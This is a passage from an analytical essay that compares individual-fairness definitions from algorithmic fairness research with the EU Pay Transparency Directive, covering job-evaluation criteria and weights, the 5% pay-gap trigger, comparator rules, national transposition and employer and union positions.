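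They turn this into two formal requirements. A fairness test must always return "fair" when the population contains only one kind of person, since there is nothing to compare. A test of individual fairness must also be able to prove any violation with a small set of people and the decisions about them. For the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough, such as Ana and Ben. They remain proof of unfairness in any larger population that includes them, as long as their chances stay the same.

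Adding people to a population can therefore never remove a violation, but taking people out can. So an employer accused of underpaying women has a reason to argue for the smallest possible population, as Terranova did, and the women have a reason to argue for a larger one. Ben-David and colleagues do not say how large the population should be, and their definitions work with any choice.

A verdict of "fair" can therefore mean only that the evidence is missing. Among Terranova's caregivers, everyone earns much the same pay for the same work, so there is no violation. Across the whole labour market, a caregiver and a prison officer with equal job evaluation points but different pay could prove a violation, provided that someone accepts the points as a measure and holds somebody responsible for both wages. Individual fairness ordinarily holds nobody responsible for both decisions, since two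 lenders may treat the same applicant differently.

Automated systems allow a partial remedy because they can calculate a chance for any file, including that of someone who never applied. If the lender moves Ben but leaves its ordinary system unchanged, an auditor can submit a copy of his file to that system, get 0.8 and prove Ana's case. The Employment Court used its hypothetical man for the same purpose, but the judges could estimate his wage only from what real employers paid. The remedy fails if the lender has also changed the ordinary system so that a file like Ben's now gets 0.5. The auditor then has to compare the two systems, and needs a rule that allows this.

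Ben-David and colleagues also want a test to identify who has been mistreated. The Lipschitz condition shows only that Ana's and Ben's chances are too far apart, so the lender could comply by cutting Ben's chance to 0.55. Adding a ranking of outcomes, in which a higher chance of a loan is better, would identify Ana as the one mistreated.

Some complaints do not need a comparator. Bartlett had a right to the minimum wage that, like the right of the voter in Westen's example, did not depend on how anyone else was treated. Ben-David and colleagues would say that breaching such a right is wrong rather than unfair. Fleisher, whose example is a capable student facing a college that rejects everyone, would call it unfair too. Either way, a worker with no comparator needs a rule that sets a minimum, because a rule about equal treatment cannot help her.

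## The European Union: job criteria set by law and agreed with workers

Two years before New Zealand narrowed its range of comparators, the European Union widened its own and wrote the criteria for job value into law. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Pay Transparency Directive or Directive 2023/970, gave the 27 member states until 7 June 2026 to pass matching national laws. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so its new duties generally do not bind private employers until their country passes such a law.

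### Four criteria and a rule on soft skills

Employers must have pay structures that let people assess whether two workers do work of equal value. The criteria must include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, the same four factors that Congress took from Corning's plan in 1963. Employers may add other criteria relevant to the job. No criterion may depend on sex, even indirectly. A lifting scale that counts only the heaviest load, like those Arthur Young criticised in Iowa, might break this rule because it favours the jobs men usually do.

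The directive also provides that "relevant soft skills shall not be undervalued". Soft skills include calming an upset patient or persuading a reluctant customer. Employers have undervalued such skills before. New York State, for example, paid nothing extra for contact with difficult clients. But the directive does not define the right value, so courts will have to decide what counts as too little. The rule will be easiest to apply to plans that leave soft skills out.

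Where workers have representatives, the employer must agree the criteria with them, but the directive has no procedure for a deadlock. Where there are no representatives, the employer chooses the criteria alone, and workers can appoint someone to represent them only later, if a pay report leads to a joint assessment.

### The employer weighs the factors

The articles do not mention weights. The preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles, leaves the weighing to the employer, who should consider how relevant each factor is to the job in question. The text does not specify whether "criteria" includes weights. If it does, the representatives must agree to those as well.

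In the EIGE example, a modest change in the weights reversed which job ranked higher, payroll officer or IT technician. Both versions use all four factors, so both appear to comply. A plan like Washington State's, which gave working conditions very little weight, would apparently comply too.

The preamble says that pay structures should allow comparisons between different jobs in an organisation, so the more sensible reading is that one set of weights applies to all of them, as in EIGE's example. Taken literally, though, the preamble would even allow different weights for different jobs, and a job could then rank higher than another despite scoring lower on every factor. Suppose job A scores 60 out of 100 for skill and 20 for working conditions, and job B scores 55 and 15. Any shared set of weights puts A ahead. If the employer weights the two factors equally for A but gives skill 90% of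 the weight for B, A gets 40 points and B gets 51.

### Categories and the 5% trigger

Employers with at least 100 workers must report their pay gaps:

| Number of workers | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 7 June 2027 | Every year |
| 150 to 249 | 7 June 2027 | Every three years |
| 100 to 149 | 7 June 2031 | Every three years |

The report must give the gap between women's and men's average pay across the whole organisation and within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. An employer and the workers' representatives must carry out a joint pay assessment if the gap in some category is at least 5% and the employer has neither justified it on objective, gender-neutral grounds nor corrected it within six months of submitting the report. The assessment must identify the reasons for the gap and the remedies. Carrying out the remedies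 includes examining the job evaluation system or creating one.

The trigger therefore depends on who shares a category. *Fictive example of a gender-neutral pay-scale review* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes two cleaning jobs. Specialised cleaners, a quarter of them women, score 75 points and earn €95. Maintenance cleaners, three-quarters of them women, score 73 and earn €90. The review puts both jobs in one band, from 71 to 80 points, and sets pay for both at €95.

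Suppose there are four cleaners in each job. If each job is its own category, the reported gap is zero, because everyone in a job earns the same. In a joint category at the old rates, the women average €91.25 and the men €93.75, a gap of 2.7%, which is too small to trigger an assessment. If the maintenance cleaners had earned €80, the gap would be 8.2% in the joint category and still zero in separate ones.

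The directive forbids arbitrary categories but doesn't say how many points make two jobs different, so someone has to decide. An employer could argue that a difference of two points justifies putting the jobs in separate categories, though Eurofound's reviewers disagreed.

### Comparison beyond one employer

A worker may compare herself with people at other employers if a single source sets the pay for both. The preamble's examples are a law, a collective agreement that covers several employers, and a holding company that fixes pay centrally for its subsidiaries. She may also compare herself with a former employee. If she can find no real comparator, she may use other evidence, such as statistics, or show how a man would have been treated in her place. According to the preamble, workers in highly segregated jobs such as care could hardly bring a claim without this hypothetical comparator.

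New Zealand's 2025 rules limit comparison by sector, while the EU's limit it by who sets the pay, which makes it easier to hold somebody responsible for the difference. Under the EU rule, a caregiver at a private care home could not use a prison officer as a real comparator unless one source set both wages. Otherwise, she would have to rely on a hypothetical male comparator.

In the earlier lending example, moving Ben to the private bank meant that Ana could no longer compare herself with him. A single-source rule would allow the comparison if the same head office wrote the lending policy for both systems, but not if each bank wrote its own.

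### Which countries have passed the law

Only three countries met the deadline, according to *Just three countries meet pay transparency deadline* (2026) from the Finnish union confederation STTK. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) listed Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia as having fully adopted the rules by 18 September. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted part of them, and 13 other countries were working on bills. Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg had published nothing. The European Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings against any country.

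Spain has since amended its main employment statute and its 2020 equal pay rules by emergency decree on 17 November (BOE, 2026, *Real Decreto-ley 39/2026*). The decree took effect two days later and implemented the directive late, according to *Novedades en cuanto al registro retributivo en el Real Decreto-ley 39/2026* (Gimeno Díaz de Atauri, 2026). Congress's standing committee ratified it on 26 November with the support of every party except Vox, which stayed away, according to *Estos son los nuevos derechos de transparencia en salarios y condiciones laborales* (Olías, 2026).

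### What employers want to change

In February 2026 BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, asked for a two-year delay and a long list of amendments. The amendments in its *Pay Transparency Directive Stop the Clock* (2026) would make the four criteria optional by changing "shall" to "may". Employers would set the criteria "in consultation with" workers' representatives instead of needing their agreement. Workers could be compared only with others in the same organisation, not with hypothetical comparators, and only firms with about 1,000 workers or more would have to report.

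The federation also wants the law to presume that an employer complies if it follows a collective agreement with gender-neutral job classes. A worker could still sue, but would first have to produce evidence against the agreement. Many agreements contain job criteria. Eurofound's *The practical implementation of the work of equal value principle* devotes six of its 16 case studies to such agreements, including those for care workers in Belgium and metalworkers in France. Making firms that follow them evaluate the same jobs again would waste effort.

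But a union's agreement to a pay scale is weak evidence that the pay is fair to women. The War Labor Board approved a lower women's rate when Westinghouse and its union both asked for one, and Iowa's union and governor bargained away part of the raises proposed for women. The directive has the same weakness because it relies on workers' representatives, though it also requires a check of the resulting pay through the 5% test. BusinessEurope would exempt employers covered by union agreements from that test.

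BusinessEurope also wants to protect privacy by allowing disclosure only where there are enough people to compare, and cites a German rule that requires six employees of the opposite sex. Under that rule, a woman in a job with five men would not learn their average pay. The directive already lets countries protect privacy by giving the figures only to workers' representatives, the labour inspectorate or an equality body, a public agency that assists victims of discrimination. They can then advise her without revealing anyone's salary. BusinessEurope would remove the representatives and equality bodies from that list.

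Ten employers' organisations also complained in June that many countries still offered small firms no technical help or training, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with delayed transposition of pay transparency directive*. The Commission refused to delay the directive. According to Agence Europe's *Hadja Lahbib rejects any pause or simplification of pay transparency directive*, the equality commissioner, Hadja Lahbib, answered that duties already varied with company size and that employers had some freedom in how they assessed work.

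### The unions' reply

*Deregulation Demands Threaten the EU's Best Chance* (Social Europe, 2026), by leaders of three Belgian union confederations, argues that the costs are small. It cites a 2020 Eurofound study that estimated them at anywhere from nothing in Estonia to between €169 and €281 a year per company in Germany. Those figures predate the directive by three years, so they describe older national reporting schemes and are a poor guide to the cost of rating every job, as Iowa did.

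The union leaders also said that the rules on comparators merely codified earlier decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. They are right about the single source and former employees, since the preamble cites a judgment for each. It cites none for the hypothetical comparator, which it presents as building on the definition of discrimination in an earlier directive, so employers have more reason to call this part new.

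The unions' figures for the cost of delay also need care. Euronews (2026) reported an estimate by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) of €4.8 billion to €7.2 billion a year, or €465 to €700 per woman. Dividing the total by the amount per woman gives about ten million women, so the estimate must cover only a minority of the women who work in the EU. In June the ETUC's deputy head put the loss at €4,256 per woman for every year without action, at least six times the amount Euronews reported. The higher figure is probably closer to the whole pay gap, which no reporting rule could close in a year.

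### An outside metric or one agreed at work

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the similarity metric, or a civil rights organisation to propose it. The directive resembles their scheme but divides the work differently:

| | Dwork and colleagues' proposal | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An outside body supplies the metric | The law names four factors, the employer and workers' representatives agree the criteria, and the employer weighs them |
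| Publicity | Anyone can see the metric | Workers can see the criteria, and the public can see each organisation's overall pay gaps |
| Appeal | Open discussion and revision | Courts, with full compensation |
| Cost | Presumably falls on the outside body, once for each task | Falls on every employer, with tools supplied by governments |

Dwork and colleagues distrusted the firm that makes the decisions, which they called the vendor. In their scheme, a trusted party holds people's data and does the classifying, and the vendor's only input is a loss function that expresses its preferences. Under the directive, the employer holds the pay records, groups the jobs, weighs the factors and pays the wages, and workers' representatives are the main check on the employer.

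That check would be hard to copy in lending, because workers share an employer for years and can elect representatives to bargain for them, while loan applicants are strangers who may never deal with the lender again. A civil rights or consumer organisation would have to speak for applicants, and the law would have to give it the power to refuse a lender's criteria, as workers' representatives can under the directive.

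The directive requires much less publicity than Dwork and colleagues proposed. Employers must make the criteria they use to set pay easily accessible to their workers, but listing the four factors without their weights might be enough. A worker can also ask for the average pay of women and men in her category, and the employer has two months to answer. Outsiders cannot see the criteria, so a researcher could not check whether two hospitals value nursing differently.

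Workers have a much stronger right of appeal under the directive than in the proposal by Dwork and colleagues, who wanted a metric that people could keep refining but described no procedure for somebody who thinks it is wrong. Under the directive, if a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. An employer that has breached its transparency duties bears that burden from the start, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional. Compensation has no upper limit.

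Courts can also order an employer to take measures, which according to the preamble may include reviewing its pay system based on a gender-neutral job evaluation. The Ninth Circuit had declined to require Washington State to follow a job evaluation it already had. The European remedy covers only discrimination between women and men. A warehouse worker whose job has the same points as a truck driver's but pays less has no claim under it if men hold both jobs, although the Lipschitz condition would protect him.

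The directive also gives some protection against employers regrading jobs to hide pay gaps. Labour inspectorates and equality bodies can ask for the pay gaps by category for the previous four years, and a sudden fall after an employer redraws its categories would give them a reason to ask why. They would still need the old job ratings to tell a correction from the kind of regrading the Trenton plaintiffs alleged, and the directive does not expressly require employers to keep those ratings.

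A single metric for mortgages could serve every mortgage lender, whereas thousands of employers must each assess their own jobs. Governments can reduce this duplicated work with shared tools. Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) reports that Slovakia's labour ministry has issued 106 pages of guidance on job evaluation, pay structures and related matters. However, a plan for one workplace needs to compare only the jobs there, which is much easier than comparing every possible borrower.

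### How Dutch citizens would share out extra pay

Where the truth is out of reach, Dwork and colleagues would accept society's best approximation of it, which could draw on the views of people who are neither employers nor employees of the firm. *What Counts when it Comes to Salary?* (Bootsma, van de Glind and colleagues, 2026, *Compensation and Benefits Review*) asked over 3,700 Dutch citizens to distribute extra salary among various jobs and explain their choices.

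They used Participatory Value Evaluation. TU Delft's *PVE as a policy evaluation instrument* describes how participants choose among several options under a limit, such as a fixed government budget. The limit forces people to set priorities, because money spent on one option is no longer available for another, whereas an ordinary survey lets them say that nurses, teachers and cleaners all deserve more.

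The researchers compared the participants' arguments with the criteria in formal job evaluation systems. These systems already covered well the considerations that participants put first, such as the education a job requires, its complexity and its working conditions. But participants also stressed a job's contribution to society and the scarcity of people to do it, which formal systems often leave out.

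Bootsma and colleagues concluded that the systems remain broadly consistent with public reasoning. Three of the nine researchers work for a Dutch foundation for job evaluation in health care, which has an interest in that conclusion. They also recommended a wider public discussion of what pay should reward. Agreement on the criteria is weak evidence of agreement on the weights, since one person who mentions education may want it to count for 10% of the points and another for 50%. Participants were also sharing out extra pay, so someone who gave more to nurses may have thought that nurses earn too little now, not that nursing is worth more than engineering.

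The directive would let an employer and its workers add societal contribution as a fifth factor if they consider it relevant to the jobs. Suppose a caregiver's job and a salesperson's job both score 600 points out of 1,200. If the new factor gets a tenth of the total weight, taken proportionally from the other four, and the caregiver's job scores 90% on it and the salesperson's 30%, their totals become 648 and 576. Evaluators would probably find societal contribution harder to rate than schooling, and workers in the lower-scoring jobs might well dispute the ratings.

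Scarcity is a feature of the labour market rather than the job. If programmers became plentiful, a plan that counted scarcity would lower their points even though their work had not changed. Counting scarcity would also bring market wages, and any discrimination in them, back into the measure. An employer can instead pay a separate supplement for jobs it cannot fill. The directive allows differences in pay that are explained by factors unrelated to sex, so the employer could defend the supplement with evidence of unfilled vacancies and withdraw it when the shortage ends.
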